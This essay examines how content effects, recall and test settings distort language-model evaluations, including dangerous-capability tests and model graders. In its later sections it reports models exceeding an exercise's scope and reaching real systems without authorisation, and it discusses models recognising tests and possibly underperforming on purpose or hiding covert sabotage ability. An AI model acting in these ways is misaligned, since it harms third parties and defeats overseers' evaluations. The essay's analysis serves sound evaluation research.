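Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, someone's ability, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where it explains why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. In one of his examples, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated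 without support. They expected the objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor motor control.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a very nervous student may perform badly despite having it. They argue that researchers who study language models look out for the cheat and forget the nervous student. They describe three kinds of factor that can hide a model's ability:

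- **Auxiliary task demands** are parts of a test that the model finds hard but that have nothing to do with the ability in question.
- **Computational bottlenecks** leave the model too little processing to reach the answer. GPT-5-nano's large gain on Japanese syllogisms at higher reasoning effort fits this description.
- **Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process inside the model disrupts another that would have solved the problem. The attention heads that seemed to disturb GPT-2 Medium's reasoning circuit are a likely example.

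Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands matter. They used more and less demanding methods to test the same abilities in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave the higher probability. To answer the question, the model has to understand an instruction and turn its preference into a "1" or a "2". For analogies between number patterns, they compared having the model write out the answer with having it choose from a list.

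The less demanding method generally gave better results, and it helped smaller models most. That difference between small and large models was significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. It was not significant for puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one of these, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so changing the response format did not uncover a hidden ability here. (Hu and Frank did not test whether step-by-step reasoning would have.)

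Reducing a test's side demands does not necessarily make it more lenient. Hu and Frank point out that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes the side demands even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Unequal demands can also distort comparisons between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

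Firestone suggests three remedies: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each. Some image-recognition networks, which have to pick from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a pattern of meaningless bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, even though the mistake looks very unhuman. In tests of belief bias, a model that must answer in one word is most naturally compared with a person in a hurry, and time pressure increases people's bias too.

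### Is setting belief aside part of reasoning?

The sceptic can fairly reply that ignoring plausibility is part of judging validity, so a reasoner who can't do it lacks part of that ability. By contrast, finding a letter's position in a shuffled alphabet may have little to do with analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf propose deciding such cases by finding the cause of the failure inside the model. If the cause lies in parts that contribute nothing to the model's normal successes, the demand is auxiliary. The evidence on belief bias is mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, the interfering heads lay outside the circuit that solved the syllogisms, which suggests an auxiliary problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, the signals for "valid" and "plausible" overlap. Steering the model away from plausibility made it less accurate on items where plausibility and validity agree. Plausibility had been helping the model on those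 items, so by this test its harm on the other items is not merely auxiliary.

In Qwen2.5-32B, belief bias looks like a real limit on quick judgements, so it would be wrong to excuse all belief bias as a side demand. But the limit doesn't extend to everything the model can do, since writing out its steps removed most of its errors on conflict items.

### What would count against competence?

If every wrong answer can be blamed on the prompt, the format or the time limit, the claim that a model can reason is untestable. This is the sceptic's best reply, and it means that anyone who explains a failure this way has to derive testable predictions from the explanation. For example, if analogy problems with a shuffled alphabet are hard because they require counting letters, accuracy should recover when counting is no longer needed, and counting tasks that involve no analogy should also be hard.

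Such predictions can fail. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that might only be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

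He gives a similar case for machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out sharper human eyesight as an explanation.

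For syllogisms, the following results would count heavily against a general ability:

- The bias stays large when the model has ample room to reason, has seen worked examples and has shown that it understands what "valid" means.
- With plausibility held fixed, the model accepts invalid arguments as often as valid ones.
- The model does no better than chance on a balanced set of arguments with nonsense terms.

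The help must also not supply the ability being tested. A logic program supplies it when the program determines whether an argument is valid, and training on thousands of labelled syllogisms may create the ability instead of revealing it.

### How can recall and a general procedure work together?

A model can both recite memorised answers and reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on small networks that learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network could form a general method of adding while it still held memorised answers. The memorised answers kept its accuracy on new sums low until later training removed them. Other researchers found fully trained networks that used several methods at once.

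Different mixtures predict different patterns of results.

| What produces the answers | Familiar problems | New names or numbers | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | High accuracy | Near chance | Answers that fit the old rule |
| A narrow procedure | High accuracy | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
| A general procedure that recall helps or disturbs | High accuracy | Slightly lower | Lower, but better with more reasoning |
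| A general procedure alone | High accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy, unless the new rule is harder |

GPT-4 did well on unseen sums in base 10 but poorly in base 9, which is consistent with a narrow procedure for addition. Recall alone does not explain its success on unseen sums, or why models that do better under the usual rules mostly do better under changed ones. Models did slightly worse on passages with invented details, which is consistent with a general procedure aided by familiar facts, though harder or faulty questions could also explain the drop.

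Accuracy on syllogisms gives a rough estimate of how often a model uses logic. If a model applies a perfect logical procedure to some share of the problems, g, and goes by plausibility on the rest, it will get every agreeing item right but will get a conflict item right only when it uses logic. Its accuracy on conflict items therefore equals g, which would be 0 for a model that went by plausibility alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, this gives a g of 0.64 with one-word answers and 0.90 with written steps.

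Instead of switching between methods like this, the model could weigh logic and plausibility together on every problem, with plausibility deciding the close cases. Errors should then become more common as conclusions become harder to believe, whereas a model that switched would do equally badly on mildly and wildly implausible ones. A test with several levels of plausibility could distinguish the two accounts, but accuracy in the four cells can't.

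### What do the proofs of autumn 2026 add?

The strongest evidence that models do more than recall comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls the proof "AI-written". It is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

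A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed the result.

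OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture a month earlier. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October. The key was a newly constructed differential equation, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension.

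Neither conjecture had a known proof that a model could have memorised. How plausible a step sounds also has no effect on whether a proof checker accepts it, so these results show that AI systems can reach new conclusions by formally valid steps.

Another result in the same announcement resembles a conflict item from a belief-bias test. OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. According to the same news report, researchers generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. A system that accepted only plausible conclusions would not have reached this result.

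Recall still played a part in this kind of work. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the technique appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had probably learned the technique from published papers, but it had to work out that the technique applied to these problems.

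### Why don't the proofs rule out content effects?

A finished proof shows what a whole process achieved, which may include discarding many failed attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a hard step succeeds and a checker recognises every success. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, even though nearly every attempt fails. Some attempts could fail because a false step looked plausible, and the final proof would not show this.

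Random text would never produce a proof of this length, so the achievement isn't luck. The system must propose good steps often enough for the search to find them. But a success rate high enough for a search can be far too low for a single unaided answer.

OpenAI's release of 6 October shows how much selection can matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the release covered 372 of them, about 9 percent. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

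The Lean version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the proof, so a formal checker may not have guided the search for the argument. Even so, a model that works on a proof can reread and correct its steps, unlike a model that must say "valid" or "invalid" at once. Nobody appears to have published a belief-bias test of the systems behind these proofs. Giving them a balanced set of syllogisms, once with one-word answers and once with room to reason, would show whether their quick judgements still depend on what the arguments are about.

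## What do content effects mean for dangerous-capability evaluations?

Content effects can raise or lower the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and which error matters more depends on how someone would carry out the harm. The evidence is mostly indirect. Nobody appears to have published a study of belief bias inside such an evaluation, and the earlier work that Bertolazzi and colleagues list covers the card task, syllogisms and rules of propositional logic. Applying those results to tests of biology or hacking is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from hacking challenges in which researchers changed the names in the code. The changes had almost no effect on performance in easy challenges and somewhat more in hard ones.

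### How does a score become a claim about risk?

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, and its developer concludes that it could help someone start an outbreak. The conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. The questions represent the work that a person would have to do to cause harm.
2. The model answered correctly because it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
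3. The ability carries over to real conditions, with real users, equipment and obstacles.

A developer who takes a low score as a sign of safety has to make similar assumptions, because a model can fail a test for reasons that wouldn't stop it from helping in real use.

The first assumption is weak for many cybersecurity tests. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. In four of them, more than 95 percent of the questions tested knowledge and almost none tested analysis. The total score on such a test is a very poor measure of analysis. For example, a model that gets 95 percent of the knowledge questions right will score about 91 percent overall if it solves a fifth of the analytical questions and 94 percent if it solves four fifths. These benchmarks cover cybersecurity in general, so they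 are not dangerous-capability evaluations in the strict sense, but readers could easily mistake a high score for evidence that a model can attack a network.

The second assumption fails when a model recalls an answer that it was supposed to work out. Hacking challenges often come from public competitions, so their solutions may be in the training data.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares review studies that gave people access to language models. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although the novices made modest gains on intermediate steps. But on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The reviewers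 conclude that AI currently helps more with digital work than with physical work. They also mention a later argument that such trials understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, illustrates the difference between scoring well and posing a risk. The best model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering in their own specialities. Chan and colleagues point out that this result doesn't establish that the model could guide anyone through a whole experiment.

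### What makes a test overestimate or underestimate danger?

Leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that has only memorised "the answer to question 12 is B" can't use that to help an attacker. But a leak doesn't always make the score misleading, since the model may have memorised the fact behind the answer, which could be very useful to an attacker.

Stand-in tasks can be harder or easier than the dangerous tasks they replace. Testers often replace a hazardous subject with a harmless or fictional one to avoid publishing a recipe or having anyone carry it out. If the stand-in uses an invented organism, the model loses whatever help it gets from familiar details, which added 1 to 5 points in MemoReason. A harmless but common laboratory procedure may be much better documented than the dangerous one, which would make the stand-in too easy.

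Developers sometimes deliberately make a model less capable with dangerous content than with harmless content. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then restored a modest ability with these viruses by training the model further. Testing the original Evo 2 on harmless sequences would therefore overestimate its ability with dangerous ones. Testing it on dangerous sequences would underestimate what a determined user could get from it with further training.

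Test settings can also lower a model's score. GPT-5-nano made about 30 times as many errors on Japanese syllogisms at minimum reasoning effort as at medium, and testing a dangerous task at the minimum setting might likewise miss an ability. Other settings can hide an ability completely. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark limited answers to five tokens, which was below the minimum accepted by the service running GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3 percent only because the error messages happened to contain some of the right letters. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 percent. This failure had nothing to do with content, but it changed the score far more than most of the content effects described so far, and an evaluator who saw only the score couldn't tell whether content or a setting had caused it.

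Errors in answer keys also distort scores. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, then had an automated system check 998 of them against authoritative sources. It confirmed 238 errors in the key, or 23.8 percent of those checked, and judged 653 of the official answers to be right. Because the researchers checked only suspicious questions, the 23.8 percent isn't an estimate of the error rate across all questions. Their method would also miss any error that most models share. If the official answer is plausible but wrong, and most models choose it for the same reason as the people who wrote the key, the question isn't flagged and those models get credit for a wrong answer.

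Refusals are a different kind of content effect, since the subject matter determines whether the model attempts the problem. A tester who counts refusals as failures measures a mixture of ability and willingness. That may be reasonable for estimating what the public can get from a released product, but it is a mistake for estimating what the model could do for someone who gets around its refusals.

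### Do new names make hacking challenges harder?

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to exploit a weakness in a program to find a secret piece of text, the flag. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 of these challenges from two public benchmarks and made 24 versions of each. Every version of a challenge had the same weakness and solution. In some, they replaced the names of variables and functions with unrelated programming terms or random strings in various languages. In others, they added loops, conditions, functions or comments that did nothing.

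They tested nine models, four of them at two reasoning settings. The models could run commands and write code. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 1,040 attempts that succeeded.

| Added to the code | Original names | New names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0 | 97.3 | 0.7 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 0.9 |
| Conditions | 95.1 | 91.0 | 4.1 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 4.9 |
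| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 8.3 |

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to renaming. The first row supports this, but the researchers had picked its challenges because strong models could already solve them, which left almost no room for an effect. Success rates were lower with new names in all six rows, and the difference grows as the challenges get harder. The odds of failure were 1.3 to 2 times as high with new names. The margins of error overlap or touch in every row, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

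The failures suggest that the new names made the models use more tokens but did not mislead them. Across the whole experiment, 97.9 percent of failures occurred because the model used up its allowance of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1 percent because it submitted three wrong flags. Some of the new names were long strings in several languages, which take more tokens to read and write. A larger allowance might therefore shrink the gap, and an attacker with money could pay for one.

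Higher reasoning effort made little difference here, although it removed most of the bias on syllogisms. Even at the lower setting, the models worked in steps, running a command and reading the result before choosing the next one, so they didn't have to answer at once.

The experiment removed helpful names, but it didn't test names that suggest the wrong answer. A function called "check_password" that accepts any password would be closer to a conflict item. A model biased towards plausible conclusions might read the name, assume the function works and miss the weakness. Real programs contain code like this, since programmers usually believe their functions do what their names describe. A hacking test with matched sets of accurate, meaningless and misleading names would come close to measuring belief bias in a dangerous capability.

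### When is recall itself the danger?

The threat model determines whether it matters that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. Someone who wants to break into a computer with outdated software may need only a published description of a known weakness. A model that recalls the description accurately is as useful to them as one that works it out. The model that relies on recall would score lower on an invented system, but it would be no less dangerous in this case. If the target is a company's own unpublished software, the model has nothing to recall, so its performance on unfamiliar code is a better guide to the risk.

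Anthropic similarly distinguishes between novel and known weapons. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons, and ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a separate category for weapons that are not novel. For known weapons, evaluators should worry less about whether a model remembers an answer than about whether the answer is correct and complete. A score that comes mostly from recall is weak evidence that a model could help develop novel ones.

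A model's recall adds to the risk only if it gives people something they couldn't easily find already. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also argue that evaluators should report how much a model helps each kind of user separately. A lone amateur mainly gains information and troubleshooting help, but still lacks equipment and skill. An organised group can do more with the same information. A state gains relatively little because it already has experts, though even a small gain could matter given its resources.

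As with long sums, a small gap in accuracy per step becomes a larger gap in overall success when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time with familiar details will complete the attack about 60 percent of the time. If its accuracy per step falls to 92 percent with unfamiliar details, it will complete the attack about 43 percent of the time.

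Retries, however, reduce the impact of a content effect, as they do in the search for a proof. If an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, a content effect that halves the success rate will delay the attacker more than stop them. This applies to many computer attacks, where attempts are quick and inexpensive. It applies much less to laboratory work, where each attempt takes time and materials and the cause of a failure may be unclear.

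### What did ABC-Bench find?

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experts on three biological tasks that differ in how much people have published about them. The model must design pieces of DNA that join into a given sequence, write a program for a laboratory robot that joins such pieces, and disguise a DNA order so that suppliers' checks don't recognise it. Methods for the first two are public, but the researchers say the literature contains no method for the third.

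Seven principles have been proposed for dangerous-capability tests. A test should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, give the model the tools it would have in practice, and be quick to run. The tests as a set should cover a varied range of abilities and the successive steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, preferably done by a program that checks the result. The model's results should also be compared with those of a precisely described group of people. ABC-Bench used biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience who could also program.

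Three of the eight models refused the disguise task on every attempt, and another refused it on more than 90 percent of attempts. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for the other four models and the experts.

| | DNA design | Robot program | Disguising an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
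| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Average of the four | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are strong on established methods and weaker where they have to solve a new problem. The models' lead over the experts fell from 0.50 on the robot program to 0.33 on disguising an order, while the experts did about as well on both tasks. The experts' scores are evidence against the simpler explanation that disguising an order is harder for everyone. The results fit the idea that published methods helped the models, but the three tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to familiarity.

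All four models beat the average expert even on the unpublished task, so an evaluator would be wrong to dismiss their high scores on the other tasks as "only recall" and therefore harmless.

The comparison with experts probably overstates the models' relative ability. Every task required code, and some experts lost points for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally do this work with a dedicated design tool or by hand. The coding format was a side demand that hurt the experts more than the models, whereas the usual complaint about tests of language models is that such demands hurt the models more.

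Scores can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on DNA design, but the researchers excluded the problems it refused, which were more than half of the total. Counting refusals as failures would have put its score below 0.50. Excluding them is better for measuring ability, though the problems a model agrees to answer may not be representative of the full set.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high on programming the robot in a real laboratory. Its programs assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the simulation. In the laboratory, a person passed on any error messages and let the model correct its program, whereas in the simulation the model could check its own work but didn't always do so thoroughly. The simulated test therefore underestimated what the model could do with a little ordinary help. But the laboratory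 experiments used a standard kit with the manufacturer's instructions, so they don't show that the ability extends to unfamiliar procedures.

### Why is underestimation serious when a developer claims a model is safe?

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because it has no tendency to do so, or because safeguards would prevent it. If the argument relies on limited capability and a test misses an ability, the main reason for thinking the model safe no longer holds. Overestimating capability also does harm, since it can delay a useful product or restrict it needlessly, but people usually notice these problems and can correct them.

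METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a recent argument that risk was low relied on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the report.

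The risk report's first claim in that argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. One limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Content effects could cause such an underestimate. A model might do worse on a covert sabotage test with an invented company and unfamiliar code than it would in the real code it works on every day. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

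Small errors in a score matter most near a threshold. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model scores 50 percent, and the model scores 46 percent on questions about invented organisms. If familiar details raised scores as much as they did in MemoReason, the model would score between 47 and 51 percent on real organisms. An error of that size would not change the decision for a model that scored 10 percent.

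Evaluators are also running out of tests that strong models fail. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged, partly from the general trend and evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities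 were also getting harder to measure.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, combine old and new tests. In a summary included in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. One required the model to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Such a task has no short answer to memorise, so leaks are less of a concern, but someone has to judge the report's quality.

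### Do model graders prefer plausible answers?

Evaluators often have a language model grade written answers, because experts are expensive and slow. If the grader has a belief bias, it will tend to accept wrong answers that sound right and reject correct ones that sound wrong. Studies outside dangerous-capability testing have found both kinds of mistake.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when model graders accepted wrong physics answers, it was typically because the answers looked structurally plausible. Graders given the correct solution made fewer of these mistakes but rejected 12 correct answers instead of 9, usually because the answers were in an unexpected form. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human examiners found "cardinal errors" in models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. An automatic grader overvalued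 length and style, and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as nearly good enough to pass.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether graders' beliefs affect their grading. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the true reference with a false one, so that a candidate matching the false reference should count as correct, whatever the grader believes. The false reference was either a plausible alternative or a random answer from the same set of questions, often an absurd one. The table shows how accurately four of the models graded answers to science questions, in percent.

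| Grader | True reference | Random false reference | True reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

(The true-reference figures differ because half of the candidates were written to match the false reference, so the two comparisons use different candidates.)

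Half of the candidate answers matched the reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50 percent. GPT-4o did no better than that with random false references. Most of the graders' mistakes were rejections of answers that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose false references that the grader believed, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The graders could evidently follow the instructions, but they often didn't when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

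Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary one, and GPT-5 lost only 1 to 2 points. A current reasoning model is therefore a much safer grader than GPT-4o, at least for short factual answers. The physics study found the opposite weakness, too much trust in the reference solution. In some cases, five graders received a solution with a small, deliberate error, and all five marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't match. A small calculation error may not contradict anything the grader learned in training, as an absurd answer to a familiar question would.

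Grading mistakes distort low scores most. Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 15 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right 20 percent of the time would score 31 percent, because most of its answers are wrong and the grader accepts some of them. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would score 79 percent. A grader that accepts wrong answers because they sound plausible therefore makes weak models look more dangerous than they are. If it also rejects unfamiliar methods, it will hide the abilities that matter most for novel threats.

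Several graders aren't necessarily better than one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the graders share, and models trained on similar text may well rate the same wrong answers as plausible.

Letting the grader investigate doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model with access to a database had to judge whether another model had moved the database's contents correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but still marked the work as a failure because a note from an earlier screening falsely suggested a problem. ABC-Bench avoids most of these difficulties because a program tests each result against fixed criteria, but that is possible only where correct answers are easy to specify.

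### Can the subject matter reveal that a task is a test?

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Models can sometimes recognise a dangerous request even when its wording conceals its purpose. Liu and colleagues worded the disguise task in ABC-Bench this way, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic still noticed and refused. This doesn't show that the models recognised the task as a test.

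In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the improvement might not last outside the test.

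An implausible scenario could be one of the clues that a task is a test. For example, a bank with three customers and its passwords in an open file looks like an exercise. But this dispute doesn't isolate the effect of implausible details. To do that, researchers would need to compare realistic and implausible versions of the same task, matched in other respects, and measure how often the model treats each as a test.

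The opposite confusion has also occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Whatever the cases show about the models' intentions, they are direct evidence that some of the hacking ability these tests measure works on real targets.

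## How should an evaluation control for content?

An evaluation can control for content by giving a model a familiar and an unfamiliar version of each problem and comparing its two answers. If the versions are otherwise equally hard and are graded the same way, the difference in accuracy is the effect of the subject matter. This takes more work than an ordinary test, and many benchmarks lack even simpler safeguards.

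### What do current tests leave out?

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent gave evidence of construct validity. Although 78 percent defined what they were meant to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested. In 27 percent, the developers chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain. Choosing questions this way can build a content effect into a test. For example, no-calculator exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

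Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68 percent of them rely on single exchanges with a model, and only 38 percent take their definitions from an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

A benchmark may not measure the ability it is labelled with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more like each other than like a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. One possible reason is that larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "abilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores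 with standard statistical methods often reflect model size instead. Matched items avoid this problem because the same model answers both forms.

### What are the steps?

| Step | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the ability claimed and the decision that depends on it | A score that could mean several things |
| 2. Write each item in familiar, unfamiliar and belief-conflicting forms | Help or harm from the subject matter |
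| 3. Check that the forms are equally hard | Mistaking a harder problem for a content effect |
| 4. Add a comprehension check | Mistaking a misread rule for bad reasoning |
| 5. Test at high reasoning effort, with suitable tools | Settings that hide an ability |
| 6. Grade without knowing the form | A grader's own beliefs |
| 7. Report both accuracies, the gap, the error ratio and an interval | Small gaps that hide low scores, and chance differences that look real |

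For the first step, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating how people should interpret the score, which population it covers, how the test will run and what decision it will inform. For example, "can find the fault in a network it has never seen, from a written description" is better than the vaguer "can reason about computer networks" because it makes clear that the score should reflect performance on unfamiliar networks.

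In an invented item for such a test, the model first reads the rule that a device works unless something it needs, directly or indirectly, has failed.

| Form | Facts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The printer needs the router, and the router needs the power supply. The power supply has failed. | Does the printer work? |
| Unfamiliar | The larkbox needs the tinwheel, and the tinwheel needs the stonelamp. The stonelamp has failed. | Does the larkbox work? |
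| Belief-conflicting | The power supply needs the router, and the router needs the printer. The printer has failed. | Does the power supply work? |

The answer is "no" each time, although in reality a power supply works without a printer. The difference between the first two forms measures how much familiar content helps, and the difference between the last two measures how much contrary beliefs hurt. Without the middle form, a test couldn't separate these two effects. Half of the items should have the answer "yes", so that a bias toward one answer isn't mistaken for reasoning. The invented names are made of common words so that they are easy to read and write.

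The belief-conflicting form of a test suits claims about reasoning from supplied information. It is a poor choice when the ability being tested includes knowing facts, since a chemist, for example, can refuse to plan an experiment around false chemistry without lacking skill.

### Are the forms equally hard?

Items with the same solution can still differ in difficulty. Honarvar and colleagues altered hacking challenges without changing the weakness to exploit, but combining several alterations forced the models to use their tools in more sophisticated ways.

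Human solvers are an imperfect check because people show content effects too. If they also do worse on the unfamiliar form, the items may be harder, or the people may lack the help of familiar details. Human solvers are most useful for finding ambiguous or unanswerable items, and they should have plenty of time. If the problem has a formal structure, a reference program can confirm that both forms have the same answer and take the same number of steps, because the names don't affect how it runs.

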